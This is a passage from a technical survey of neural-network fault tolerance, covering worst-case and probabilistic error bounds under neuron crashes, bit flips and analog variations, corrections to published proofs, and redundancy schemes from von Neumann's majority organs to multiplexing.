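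There is a smaller gap in the proof that robust networks exist. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui set out to prove that for any list of failures and any ε′ below ε, some network achieves the accuracy ε′ and stays within ε after those failures. They take a sufficiently accurate network and make its layers large enough to satisfy the condition. But larger layers alone would increase Fep, since the layer sizes multiply the error, so the weights have to shrink at the same time. Splitting every neuron into k identical copies and dividing all the outgoing weights by k fixes the proof, because it leaves the network's function unchanged and reduces Fep to roughly 1/k of its former value.

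The more practical difficulty is estimating ε′, the network's largest error over all possible inputs. For a learned task, the designer knows the right answer only for a finite set of examples. An estimate based on those examples may be too low, which would make the budget too large.

### Spending the budget on purpose

A network's budget can also pay for deliberate savings. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui's main example is numerical precision. Storing each neuron's output in fewer bits saves memory but makes every neuron slightly wrong. No neuron has failed, so each $a_j$ is now simply $K N_j w_m^{(j)}$. If the outputs in layer *l* are wrong by at most $\lambda_l$, the same reasoning as before limits the change in the network's output to

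$$w_m^{(L+1)} \big( N_L \lambda_L + N_{L-1} \lambda_{L-1}\, a_L + \dots + N_1 \lambda_1\, a_2 a_3 \cdots a_L \big) .$$

Suppose the first layer of the example network has 10 neurons, and both layers round their outputs to evenly spaced values between 0 and 1. The bound on the output error is then 2.25 times the largest rounding error. Four bits give 16 possible values and a rounding error of at most 1/30, so the output moves by at most 0.075. Three bits give a rounding error of up to 1/14 and a bound of 0.161, just over the budget.

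The budget also determines how many slow neurons the next layer can skip. In the example, the network could calculate its output once 17 of the 20 second-layer values arrive. Alternatively, the second layer could proceed without one first-layer value, but the budget does not cover both. Any budget used to skip slow neurons is also unavailable for real crashes.

El Mhamdi and Guerraoui also describe a trade-off between robustness and ease of learning. Lowering K reduces Fep, but it makes each neuron respond less sharply to differences in its input, so the network may need more neurons and more training. Smaller weights also reduce Fep, but the network then needs more neurons to reach the same sums. Inside the network, the two changes are equivalent, because El Mhamdi and Guerraoui change K by multiplying the sigmoid's input by a constant, which has the same effect as multiplying the neuron's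 incoming weights and bias by that constant. A network that learns larger weights to compensate for a lower K therefore becomes no more robust. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui suggest minimising Fep during training, but they did not try this.

### Thirty layers

Fep is easy to calculate because it is a product, but that product also makes it useless for large networks. In a sigmoid network with thirty layers of 1,000 neurons each, a largest weight of 0.1 between layers and a largest output weight of 0.001, each layer can multiply an error by K × N × $w_m$ = 0.25 × 1,000 × 0.1 = 25. An error in the first layer passes through 29 more layers, so the bound for a single crash is 25²⁹ × 0.001, or more than 10³⁷.

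This network's output cannot move by more than 1, whatever happens inside it, because it is a sum of 1,000 values between 0 and 1 with weights of at most 0.001. The bound is so much larger because Fep does not account for the fact that a sigmoid neuron's output can be wrong by at most 1. To stop the error from growing, the largest weight between layers would have to be 0.004 or less. For layers of this width, a common method of random initialization gives weights a typical size of about 0.03, and the largest of a million such weights is several times that.

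Fep is so pessimistic because it is calculated as if every weight were as large as the largest one, every neuron sat at the steepest point of its curve, and all the errors had the same sign. If the signs were random, a thousand equal errors would typically add up to about 32 times one of them, not 1,000 times. El Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledged that such worst-case assumptions can be too pessimistic for the average case, and turned to the expected error instead.

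The same problem affects modern work on precision. *LAMP* (2026), a method for running language models at mixed precision, starts from the observation that worst-case bounds on rounding errors grow exponentially with a network's depth. It therefore works on the error that each step adds, which is much easier to control.

*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) used a similar approach to check whether a remote company really ran the model that a customer asked for. Processors add up numbers in different orders and round differently, so two honest runs can give slightly different results, and the checker has to know how large a difference rounding can cause. Yao and colleagues calculated worst-case bounds for one operation at a time, such as a matrix multiplication, and did not try to carry them through the whole network. Even for single operations in transformers, the errors they measured were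 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the bounds. A dishonest provider can hide cheating within that gap. When the checker relied on the worst-case bounds alone, up to 2.4% of attacks on the language model Qwen3-8B succeeded, but none succeeded when it used thresholds based on measured errors.

### Do transformers meet the premises?

Fep assumes that the weights are fixed, that a neuron's output has a maximum, and that K is finite. The feed-forward steps of a transformer have fixed weights and a finite K. GELU, a common activation function in transformers, has a maximum slope of about 1.13. But its output, like the ReLU's, has no maximum, and the values inside a model can become very large. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess et al., 2025) reports a value of 148,480 in an ordinary small transformer.

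Attention is a greater obstacle. An attention step also computes a weighted sum, but it calculates the weights from the input, so an earlier error changes both the values and the weights that multiply them. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large.

An example with single numbers in place of vectors shows why. Suppose a token with the value q attends to two others with the values a and −a. Attention weights the two values by the exponentials of qa and −qa, scaled to add up to 1, and the result is a·tanh(qa). Near q = 0, the slope of this function is a², so no single K can bound it for every a. A small error in q passes through unchanged when a is 1 but is multiplied by 100 when a is 10.

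If the inputs have a known maximum size, attention has a finite constant, though it depends on the length of the text. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) derives a bound that grows with the square root of the number of tokens. Measured growth on real text in the language models BERT and GPT-2 was slower, at about the fourth root. For a text of 10,000 tokens, the square root gives a factor of 100 and the fourth root a factor of 10. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) gives a newer bound that accounts for how a token spreads its attention over the others. Such bounds could replace K for one attention step on inputs of limited size, but they do not solve the problem of multiplying the steps together.

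Residual connections add to that problem. Each step adds its result to the vector it received, so an error reaches the next step both directly and through the added result. Even if a step does not magnify errors, the two copies can double the original error. A model with thirty blocks has sixty such steps, so the worst-case bound on the error grows by a factor of 2⁶⁰, or about 10¹⁸.

Newhouse and colleagues measured how much accuracy a transformer loses when its Lipschitz bound is kept small. They gave every part of the transformer a finite Lipschitz constant by removing the normalisation layers and changing the attention and residual connections, and they limited the size of the weights throughout training. One model with 145 million parameters had a bound below 10 for the whole network, but it predicted only 21% of tokens correctly, compared with 39% for an ordinary model. When they relaxed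 the limits enough to match the ordinary model's accuracy, the bound rose to 10²⁶⁴, which leaves no usable tolerance budget. However, the largest value they saw inside that model, on a batch of 393,000 tokens, was only 160, so in practice it operated far from the worst case.

Small networks do better. Newhouse and colleagues also trained two image classifiers that were both right about 45% of the time. One had a bound of 7,619, and the other, which had limited weights, had a bound of 15. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a tutorial on networks designed to have a small Lipschitz constant, describes how a single run of such a network can provide a guarantee against input errors. A designer who wants a useful worst-case bound probably has to build the network for it from the start. This goes against El Mhamdi and Guerraoui's original aim of making no assumptions about training.

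### Certificates for particular networks

Using more information can also tighten the guarantees. Newer methods generally examine one particular network with its actual weights, and often only one input or a small range of inputs.

*Spec2Weights* (2026) does this for rounding errors in small networks that a language model writes from a specification. It computes its bound forward through the layers, much as Fep does, but multiplies the errors by the absolute values of the actual weights instead of assuming that each equals the largest. In the two-layer example above, suppose the weights from the crashed first-layer neuron have an average size of 0.1, although the largest is 0.5. The same reasoning then limits the error from that crash to 0.025, a fifth of what Fep gives. *Spec2Weights* also uses the neurons' actual values on the input. If a ReLU neuron's sum is so far below 0 that the error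 cannot make it positive, the neuron outputs exactly 0 and passes on no error. The network's decision is certain if the final output clears the decision threshold by more than the accumulated error. This guarantee holds only if the hardware calculates with 32-bit precision, which many chips do not do by default.

In classification, the natural budget is the margin, which is the correct class's score minus the runner-up's. In *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, Evans and Tanner (2026) asked how small a change to the weights can eliminate it. The answer can be exact for one layer and one input. Suppose the layer receives the vector z, and its result must change by a vector d to produce a particular wrong output. The smallest weight change that does this has size ‖d‖/‖z‖, where size means the square root of the sum of squares. A layer is therefore more fragile if its inputs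 are large or if a small change in its result is enough to produce the wrong output. The formula assumes that one can work backwards from the network's output to that layer, at least for small changes.

Evans and Tanner give a more general bound for errors spread over several layers. If γ is the margin and L is a Lipschitz constant for the effect of the weights on the output, a change to the weights must have a size of at least γ/(√2 L) to alter the classification. With a margin of 2 and L = 10, this minimum is about 0.14. The guarantee covers only the input it was calculated for, and L may be large for the same reasons as before.

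#### Flipped bits

A hardware fault in memory often flips a single bit, which can cause a large error. If a chip stores the weight 85 as an 8-bit integer and the sign bit flips, the weight becomes −43. In *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) built a tool that checks every weight and bias of a small network for such errors, one at a time. A quantized network stores its parameters as integers of a few bits.

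The tool first represents the corrupted parameter as a range that covers every value the flips could produce. It then calculates the range of possible outputs, and splits the parameter's range into smaller pieces if the result is too imprecise. If this does not prove the network safe, the tool restates the question as an exact optimisation problem, which takes longer to solve but either proves safety or finds a harmful flip.

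Zhang and colleagues tested it on networks from a standard benchmark for aircraft collision avoidance, allowing up to four flipped bits in one parameter. For each property they tested, the quick check proved that flips in at least 98% of the parameters, on average, were harmless. But a network is safe only if this holds for every parameter, and in 133 of 165 cases the tool found at least one where flips could break the required behaviour. It proved safety in 14 cases and ran out of time in the other 18. In distributed computing terms, most of these networks have a tolerance threshold of zero when the unit of failure is a weight.

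A larger network was not necessarily safer. In a network with five layers of 30 neurons that recognises handwritten digits, no single-bit error changed the answer on any of the 20 test images. With five layers of 50 neurons, each of the 20 images tested had at least one single-bit error that changed the answer. Size also limited the tool. With five layers of 100 neurons, 54 of 360 cases exceeded the one-hour limit.

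#### Small errors in every weight

In analog chips, by contrast, all the weights are wrong at once, but each only slightly. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) shows why methods designed for uncertain inputs do not carry over to this case. If only the input is unknown, the network multiplies each unknown by a fixed weight. A ReLU network can then be written as linear equations with some yes-or-no choices, which existing solvers can handle, if slowly. If the weights are unknown too, the equations contain products of unknowns and are no longer linear.

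Wurm proved that checking a ReLU network's safety for every combination of weights within their manufacturing tolerances is ∀ℝ-complete, which means it is as hard as deciding whether a statement about polynomials is true for all real numbers. Tighter tolerances do not reduce this complexity. The proof uses parameters shared by two connections, as in convolutional networks, and leaves open how hard the problem is when only one parameter is uncertain.

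This difficulty doesn't arise when neurons crash. A network has only finitely many sets of neurons that could crash, and for any given set, the remaining weights are known and the equations are linear again. The number of sets can still be enormous, but existing solvers were built for this kind of problem.

*Formally Verifying Analog Neural Networks Under Process Variations Using Polynomial Zonotopes* (Abu-Haeyeh, Ladner and colleagues, 2026) calculates an outer limit on an analog network's possible outputs instead of an exact answer. In the circuit studied, two transistor properties account for most of the variation. The method tracks how these properties shift all the weights together, which gives a tighter limit than assuming each weight takes its own worst value. For the slowest network, the method took about 3 seconds per input after 12 minutes of preparation for the circuit design,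 whereas conventional simulation took almost a day.

They then counted the test inputs for which the method could prove the classification correct under every variation in a given range. The range is in standard deviations (σ) of the transistor properties:

| Task | Accuracy without variation | Proved within 1σ | Proved within 2σ | Proved within 3σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 98% | 96% | 95% | 27% |
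| Iris flowers | 92% | 88% | 83% | 48% |
| Handwritten digits | 87% | 78% | 71% | 59% |
| Handwritten digits, convolutional | 93% | 81% | 64% | 28% |

A real chip may still get an input right when there is no proof for it, since the calculated limits are wider than the true range of outputs. Even so, the drop at 3σ is steep for such small networks; the one for breast cancer has only three layers. Abu-Haeyeh and colleagues say that their method could handle much larger networks, but that the variations in analog versions of them would become too large for useful predictions.

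Simulating a sample of chips and averaging the results avoids this pessimism, but it can miss rare combinations that do great damage. *When Small Variations Become Big Failures* (2026) reports such cases in chips that calculate inside their memory, where small differences between devices can reduce accuracy far more than expected. One of its remedies is to check the stored values of only the most influential weights, where an error would do the most harm.

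## Random failures and average-case guarantees

A worst-case guarantee covers every set of neurons that could fail, including sets that would almost never fail together. This is appropriate if an attacker picks which neurons fail. But radiation and wear damage neurons more or less at random, so the most harmful sets may fail too rarely to matter. There are also too many sets to check. El Mhamdi and colleagues calculated that the 150-neuron satellite chip mentioned earlier could lose 50 neurons in about 2 × 10⁴⁰ ways.

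An engineer who can accept a small risk may settle for a bound on the average error or on the probability of a large error. Unlike worst-case bounds, these bounds require an assumption about how likely each set of neurons is to crash. The usual assumption is that neurons crash independently, or that every set of f neurons is equally likely to crash.

### Mean weights in place of maximum weights

In 2017, El Mhamdi and colleagues defined a network as tolerating f crashes on average if its error stays within ε when averaged over all inputs and all sets of f neurons. For a single layer, the proof follows the worst-case one, except that a randomly crashed neuron has an output weight of average size $w_{av}$, the mean of the absolute weights. If C is the largest output of any neuron in the layer, f crashes change the network's output by at most f·C·$w_{av}$ on average, and the network tolerates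 them if

$$f \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon - \varepsilon'}{C\, w_{av}}.$$

The network in the previous section's example had a budget of 0.15, one output weight of 0.1 and all the others 0.01, so the worst-case formula allowed one crash. If that network has 100 sigmoid neurons, the mean output weight is 0.0109, and the new formula allows 13 crashes on average.

Two networks with the same average error can have very different worst cases, though. The averaging and copying networks from earlier, each with 100 neurons, both have a mean weight of 0.01, so with a budget of 0.05 the formula allows five crashes in either. In the averaging network, five crashes always cause an error of 0.05. In the copying network, five random crashes have no effect 95% of the time and wipe out the whole output the other 5%, so the average error is also 0.05. An engineer with only one satellite would much prefer the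 averaging network, because five crashes can't wipe out its whole output.

For networks with several layers, El Mhamdi and colleagues replaced each layer's largest weight in the forward error propagation formula with the layer's mean absolute weight.

### Tests on small networks

They first tried this on random networks small enough to test every set of crashes. Each had four layers of four neurons, with weights drawn from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 5. They treated each intact network as the exact target, so any change in its output counted as error.

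In the ReLU networks, the error grew as K⁴ when the activation function was made K times steeper, as the formula predicts. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because if a four-layer ReLU network has no biases, multiplying every neuron's slope by K also multiplies the intact network's output by K⁴, so the error remains the same share of the output. In the sigmoid networks, the growth levelled off for large K because a sigmoid's output stays between 0 and 1. With the most harmful crashes in both cases, the ReLU networks' error on the worst input was about a hundred times their average error over all inputs.

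They also compared crashes at different depths. A crash far from the output did less harm than one close to it when K was below 1, and more harm when K was above 1. According to the formula, the crossover should instead occur where the product of K, the layer's width and the mean weight equals 1, which for these networks means a K of about 0.06. The difference probably arose because errors of opposite sign partly cancelled and saturated neurons passed on little of the error they received.

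The more realistic test used networks that recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Each had a single layer of 48 ReLU neurons and ten outputs. El Mhamdi and colleagues trained them with dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, at rates of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. They then crashed every set of up to five neurons on each of 60,000 images. This took about 10¹¹ runs of 50 microseconds each, or roughly two months of computing. They estimated that testing up to eight crashes would take more than four months even on 100 processor cores.

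The measured error stayed below the formula's estimate, slightly without dropout and by more as the dropout rate increased. The formula alone predicted that, with an allowed average error of 0.15, the network trained without dropout could not tolerate three crashes but the other three networks could. With an allowed error of 0.03, only the networks with dropout rates of 0.2 and 0.3 could tolerate one crash.

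### A counterexample with two layers

The formula for several layers is wrong as a general bound, and a very small network is enough to show it. Let the second layer have two ReLU neurons, A and B, with K = 1. Every first-layer neuron feeds A with a weight of 2 and B with a weight of 0. A's weight to the output is 2, and B's is 0. Both sets of weights have a mean of 1, so for one crash in the first layer the formula gives

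$$C \times K \times N_2 \times w_{av}^{(2)} \times w_{av}^{(3)} = C \times 1 \times 2 \times 1 \times 1 = 2C .$$

But if a first-layer neuron that should send C crashes, A's sum falls by 2C and the output falls by 4C. The formula still fails when the error is averaged. If the first-layer neurons send at least ¾C on every input, the error is at least 3C no matter which of them crashes.

The mistake is in the step of the proof that adds a layer. It multiplies the average incoming weight by the average outgoing weight, whereas an error passes through particular neurons, each with its own pair of weights. The average of a product equals the product of the averages only if the two quantities are uncorrelated. With the same mean weights, the true error depends on how they are paired:

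| Neuron A (in, out) | Neuron B (in, out) | Largest error from one crash | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 4C | 2C |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 2C | 2C |
| 2, 0 | 0, 2 | 0 | 2C |

The gap grows with the width of the layer. If one of N neurons has incoming and outgoing weights of N and all the others have weights of 0, the means are still 1, but the true error is N times what the formula gives.

The formula requires that neurons with large incoming weights not also have large outgoing weights, but training tends to produce neurons with both. In *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, Du, Hu and Lee (2018) proved that when networks of ReLU and similar neurons are trained with infinitely small steps, the sum of each neuron's squared incoming weights minus the sum of its squared outgoing weights never changes. If both sums start out small, they stay nearly equal, so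 a neuron that develops large incoming weights also develops large outgoing weights.

*On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2026) explains that a common training penalty on the sum of squared weights has a similar effect. In a ReLU neuron, an incoming weight of 4 and an outgoing weight of 1 have the same combined effect as two weights of 2, but their squares add up to 17 instead of 8, so the penalty favours the equal pair.

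The experiments were unlikely to reveal the problem. The random networks had independently drawn weights, so their incoming and outgoing weights were uncorrelated, and the dropout test used only single-layer networks, for which the formula is correct. In a trained network with several layers, errors of opposite sign may still cancel and keep the real error below the formula's value, but this is not guaranteed. The formula seems especially unsuitable for large language models because it relies on means, and these models have a few very large weights.

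A valid bound takes little extra computation. In the supplement to their 2019 paper, El-Mhamdi and colleagues replace every weight with its absolute value and multiply the layers' weight matrices together, which pairs each neuron's incoming weights with its outgoing weights. For the counterexample, this gives the right answer, 2 × 2 + 0 × 0 = 4. But like forward error propagation, this bound becomes very pessimistic in deep networks.

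### From an average to a probability

The main part of the 2019 paper replaces the average with a probability. El-Mhamdi and colleagues call a network (ε, δ)-fault tolerant if the probability that crashes increase its loss by ε or more is at most δ. Each neuron in a layer crashes independently with probability p, and the inputs are also random. One can read δ as the share of unacceptable chips when a factory makes many chips and the crashes are permanent, or as the share of unacceptable runs on a single chip with intermittent faults.

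Suppose that p is 0.01, ε is 0.05, δ is 0.005, and the loss is the error in the output. Of the two toy networks, only the averaging network meets this definition. Its error reaches 0.05 only if at least five of its 100 neurons crash, which happens about 0.3% of the time. The copying network loses its one useful neuron 1% of the time.

Such quantities are hard to calculate exactly, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues proved that even estimating the average error to within a fixed margin is NP-hard. A fast method for doing so would also solve a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Their proof uses one of these problems, subset sum, which is to decide whether some of the integers in a list add up to 0. In the list 3, −5, 2 and 8, for example, 3, −5 and 2 do. They construct a small network that takes the integers as inputs and responds only if the inputs add up to 0. When inputs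 crash at random, every subset has some chance of being the one that survives. If we ignore the trivial case in which every input crashes, the average response is therefore above 0 exactly when some subset adds up to 0.

The hardness result depends on extremely large outputs. The subset that works may survive with a probability as low as p^M, where M is the number of inputs, so the proof makes the network's output noticeable by multiplying it by 2ε/p^M, where ε is the margin of the estimate. With 50 inputs, p = 0.001 and a margin of 0.01, that factor is about 10¹⁴⁸. Elsewhere in the paper, El-Mhamdi and colleagues assume that the loss always lies between −1 and 1. Under that assumption, about 74,000 random trials are enough to estimate the average loss to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, regardless of the number of neurons.

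### What random testing can establish

Testing all 2 × 10⁴⁰ cases is impossible, but an (ε, δ) guarantee doesn't require it. If an engineer draws 300,000 random combinations of crashes and inputs and the loss never rises by ε, the probability of such a rise is below 10⁻⁵ with 95% confidence. At 50 microseconds per run, this takes 15 seconds. The result depends on the assumed probabilities being accurate, and the test needs realistic inputs, whereas the formulas based on weights alone do not.

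Sampling is standard for hardware faults in larger networks, where each trial is slower and engineers want separate failure rates for each layer and bit position. In *TreeFI*, Bires, Traiola and colleagues (2026) reduced the number of trials needed for flipped bits by accounting for the value that the fault corrupts. In the usual 32-bit format, flipping the highest exponent bit turns 0.5 into about 10³⁸ but turns 4 into almost 0. Their method divides each layer's values into ranges in which a flip has similar effects, then runs more trials in ranges where values are common and the effect of a flip is harder to predict. It needed up to 72 times fewer trials than an earlier sampling method. On one small image classifier, they could check their estimates against an exhaustive test. They considered only single, independent bit flips and note that real faults may corrupt several bits or be correlated.

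A random sample cannot show how bad the worst case is. Roy, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted search shows that random-device testing underestimates worst-case error*, studied manufacturing variations instead of crashes, in networks that run partly on simulated optical processors. Each simulated device had 32 properties, such as the alignment of a lens, that could vary within set tolerances. For each of 120 trained models, they compared 1,000 random devices with one found by deliberately searching for large errors. For every model, the device found by search had an error 1.06 to 2.71 times that of the worst random device. They drew 100,000 random devices for four of the models, and none reached the error of the device found by search on the samples used for the search.

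This doesn't contradict the random tests, because such devices are rare. Roy and colleagues estimate that at most 0.37% of random devices would be as bad as the one found by the search. If δ is 0.01, an engineer may ignore these devices, however large their errors.

Randomness in the faults also does not make it easier to check a guarantee that must hold for every input. Wurm cites a proof by Soltanalian that no always-correct method can check ReLU networks on all inputs in a reasonable time on average, even after random noise is added to every weight and bias, unless every problem in NP has a fast randomised algorithm.

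### Mean and variance in a smooth network

Sampling measures how tolerant a network is, but it does not explain why, or how to improve it. For that, El-Mhamdi and colleagues derived formulas for the mean and variance of the output error. They start from the observation that if p is small, few neurons crash, and the total effect should be close to the sum of the effects of the individual crashes. Let $y_i$ be a neuron's value and $s_i$ be that value times the rate at which the network's output y changes with it:

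$$s_i = y_i \,\frac{\partial y}{\partial y_i}.$$

A crash takes $y_i$ down to 0, so it changes the output by about −$s_i$. If each neuron in the layer crashes with probability p, the error Δ has approximately

$$\mathbb{E}\Delta \approx -p\sum_i s_i , \qquad \mathrm{Var}\,\Delta \approx p\sum_i s_i^2 .$$

Backpropagation computes all the $s_i$ in about the time it takes to run the network once. Because the $s_i$ come from the network's actual derivatives, the formulas avoid the problem with mean weights.

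When every input equals 1, the formulas give the two toy networks the same mean error but different variances. In the averaging network, y = Σ$x_i$/n, each $s_i$ is 1/n, so the mean error is −p and the variance is p/n. In the copying network, y = $x_1$, only $s_1$ is nonzero, so the mean error is −p and the variance is about p. With p = 0.001 and n = 1,000, both outputs fall by 0.001 on average, but the standard deviation is 0.001 for the averaging network and about 0.03 for the copying network.

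Extra neurons cannot reduce the mean error, because a wider layer still loses the same fraction p of its neurons on average. Width only makes the lost fraction more predictable. Multiplying every neuron's output by 1/(1 − p) would correct the mean error. El-Mhamdi and colleagues suggested this but did not develop it, because it requires knowing p exactly.

Training may already limit some of the damage from random crashes. On average, these crashes have the same first-order effect as multiplying all the layer's outgoing weights by 1 − p. At the end of training, a small change in the weights should leave the average loss on the training examples almost unchanged. El-Mhamdi and colleagues conclude that the average increase in loss from crashes is then also close to 0, and suggest this as a reason why neural networks are naturally fault tolerant. Crashes can still change the loss on a particular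 input.

#### When width helps

The variance falls as 1/n only if the network spreads its computation over the added neurons. El-Mhamdi and colleagues express this as a smoothness assumption. With the neurons of a layer arranged in a row, the weights should change only gradually from one neuron to the next. A wider network should have a finer-grained version of the same row, as a photograph with more pixels shows the same scene, and the row becomes continuous in the limit. Under this assumption, each neuron's effect on the output shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so the sum of the $s_i$ stays the same while the sum of their squares falls as 1/n. Splitting every neuron into identical copies, as in the previous section, is the simplest way to satisfy the assumption.

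Ordinary networks do not automatically satisfy the theorem's condition. With standard random initialisation, weights shrink only as 1/√n as the width n grows, so the sum of their squares stays constant and extra width does not make an untrained network more fault tolerant. In networks trained on MNIST, the derivatives shrank as the network grew, but too slowly for the theorem to apply. When El-Mhamdi and colleagues added a penalty for differences between neighbouring neurons, the derivatives shrank at the predicted rate, but accuracy fell from 98% to 90%. They argue that smooth networks can in principle represent any function, so the loss of accuracy may be avoidable. On a small dataset of Boston house prices, networks met the condition without any penalty.

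The theorem also assumes that p is at most about 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³, which the paper describes as realistic for neuromorphic chips, and that each layer has at least about a hundred neurons. A footnote sets a stricter condition for the guarantee, requiring a width between 1/p and 1/p², which is between a thousand and a million neurons per layer for p = 0.001. The theorem does not strictly apply to ReLU networks, because the ReLU has a corner at 0, but few neurons sit close enough to the corner for it to matter much in practice.

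If several layers can fail, their variances add. Each layer's contribution is inversely proportional to its width, so a narrow layer can offset the benefit of a wide one. Suppose a designer has 1,000 neurons for two layers that are otherwise equally sensitive. An even split gives a variance proportional to 1/500 + 1/500 = 0.004, while a split of 900 and 100 gives 0.011, almost three times as much.

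#### How well the formulas predict

El-Mhamdi and colleagues trained sigmoid networks of about 100 neurons on MNIST with ten different dropout rates. They checked whether the formulas could rank the networks by dropout rate, since networks trained with more dropout should tolerate crashes better. The variance formula put only 3.6% of pairs in the wrong order. A worst-case bound based on the size of the weight matrices got 25% to 32% wrong, and the formula for the mean got 41% wrong, little better than guessing. The networks differed mainly in how widely their errors varied, and hardly at all in how large the errors were on average.

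They also compared three large image classifiers on a single image, with 1% of neurons crashing in every layer. The variance was about 15,000 times higher for MobileNet, which has few parameters per layer, than for the much wider VGG16. This agrees with the theory, but MobileNet also has four times as many layers, and a comparison of three networks cannot separate the two effects.

### Taking the median of several copies

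To turn a mean and a variance into a probability, El-Mhamdi and colleagues used Chebyshev's inequality. It holds for any distribution and gives

$$\delta = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\,\Delta}{(\varepsilon - \mathbb{E}\Delta)^2}.$$

In the averaging network with n = 1,000 and p = 0.001, the error, counted as a positive loss, has mean 0.001 and variance 10⁻⁶. For an allowed error of 0.01, Chebyshev's inequality gives δ = 10⁻⁶/0.009², or about 1.2%. This is very cautious, because an error of 0.01 requires ten of the 1,000 neurons to crash, which happens only about once in ten million cases. But nobody knows the exact distribution for a complicated network, and Chebyshev's inequality may be the only bound available. Reaching δ = 10⁻⁵ with it would take about 1.2 million neurons.

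Taking the median output of several copies of the network achieves the same reliability with far fewer neurons than widening the network. Averaging the copies would be no better than widening, because one wildly wrong copy shifts the average. It barely affects the median, which is wrong only if at least half of the copies are wrong. With seven copies, at least four must fail, and if each fails independently 1.2% of the time, this happens less than once in a million cases. The seven copies have 7,000 neurons in total, compared with 1.2 million for the widened network. The median acts as a majority vote, which a weighted sum does not, but the part that calculates it must not fail.

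El-Mhamdi and colleagues built an algorithm on this idea. It trains a network with penalties for high variance, uneven weights and abrupt differences between neighbouring neurons, then calculates the mean and variance of the error. If the mean exceeds ε, the algorithm stops, because neither widening the layer nor adding copies can reduce the mean. If δ is above 1/3, it widens the layer, increases the variance penalty and trains again. Once δ is below 1/3, it makes R copies of the network and takes the median of their outputs.

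The supplement's formula for R, the number of copies, gives too small a value. It puts the probability of a wrong median at no more than (1/3)^(R/2), or about 0.002% for 20 copies. That is the probability that ten particular copies all fail, but the median can be wrong if any ten fail, and there are 184,756 ways to choose them. If each copy fails a third of the time, at least ten of 20 fail about 9% of the time. The method still works because the probability of a wrong median falls exponentially with R, but reducing the failure probability from 1/3 to 10⁻⁵ can take well over a hundred copies. Twenty are enough if each copy fails no more than 10% of the time.

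In the test on MNIST, the target was an increase in loss of less than ε = 0.009 with δ = 10⁻⁵, and the algorithm ended with 500 neurons in the first layer and R = 20. El-Mhamdi and colleagues report that simulated crashes confirmed the guarantee. Because of the error in the formula for R, a δ just below 1/3 for each copy would not have been enough to prove the guarantee. A layer of 500 neurons also meets the width condition only if p is at least 0.002, which is above the range they assume for real chips. The simulations suggest that the network was tolerant anyway. The first network the algorithm trained, before it strengthened any penalty or added any neurons, already met the target in simulation, and the algorithm continued only because it could not yet prove that the network was safe. The first rounds of smoothing then made failures more frequent.

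## Redundancy: spare neurons, copies and error-correcting codes

Taking the median of 20 copies makes a network more reliable but requires 20 times as many neurons. Whether reliability requires that many depends on the kind of redundancy. A network may have unused capacity, meaning neurons that contribute little or nothing to the output. It may have copies, meaning several neurons that compute the same value. Or it may use a code, which spreads each value over several neurons that hold different but overlapping information about it, so if one is wrong, the others can be used to correct it.

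A simple error-correcting code can be built from remainders. Each number from 0 to 14 has a unique pair of remainders after division by 3 and 5, so the remainders after division by 7 and 11 are redundant. The code represents 8 by all four remainders: 2, 3, 1, 8. If a fault changes the third remainder to 4, 8 still matches the other three, while every other number from 0 to 14 matches at most two. The receiver can therefore recover the 8, even though none of the four remainders is a copy of another.

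Unused capacity gives no such protection, so a very large network can still have a single point of failure. The copying network from earlier sections has 99 spare neurons but still fails if it loses the first neuron. El-Mhamdi and colleagues warn that any layer with too few neurons also becomes a single point of failure. For example, if a million neurons send everything they compute through one neuron, the network depends on that neuron. Copies have a similar weakness if a single component counts their votes.

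### Von Neumann's majority organs

Von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, studied machines in which every component can fail, including the ones that correct errors. His basic component, the majority organ, has three inputs and outputs the value, 0 or 1, that at least two of them carry. With a small probability ε it outputs the opposite. Suppose the three inputs should all be equal, and each is independently wrong with probability η. The output is then wrong with probability

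$$\eta^* = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)(3\eta^2 - 2\eta^3),$$

where 3η² − 2η³ is the chance that at least two inputs are wrong. An organ that fails 1% of the time reduces an error rate of 5% to about 1.7%. Further rounds of voting bring it down to about 1.03%, but never below 1%, because the last organ can always fail.

If ε is 1/6 or more, voting can't keep errors in check, and the error rate drifts towards 1/2, where the output carries no information. Later work found that such limits are sharp. According to *Reliable computation from contextual correlations* (2017), noisy gates with k inputs can compute every Boolean function reliably if and only if their error rate is below a value that depends on k. For three inputs, that value is von Neumann's 1/6.

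A computer also has to combine different values, and each such step can raise the error rate from η to as much as ε + 3η. Von Neumann's first design therefore voted after every step. To give each vote three independent inputs, it ran three copies of everything before it. This works if ε is below 0.73%, but the number of components triples with every step. A calculation 160 steps long would need about 2 × 10⁷⁶ times as many components, which von Neumann estimated to be somewhat more than the number of electrons in the universe.

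### Multiplexing

Von Neumann's second design, multiplexing, replaces each wire with a bundle of N wires and each component with N components that work in parallel. A bundle means 1 if at least 93% of its wires carry a 1, and 0 if at most 7% do. Anything in between counts as a malfunction. Each calculating step adds errors, so a restoring stage follows it. In the version with majority organs, this stage shuffles the wires and sends them in groups of three through the organs, each of which takes a majority vote. If the organs work, a bundle with 20% of its wires wrong comes out with about 10% wrong, and a second round leaves 3%. The shuffling is essential because a vote among wires from the same component, which share its errors, would correct nothing.

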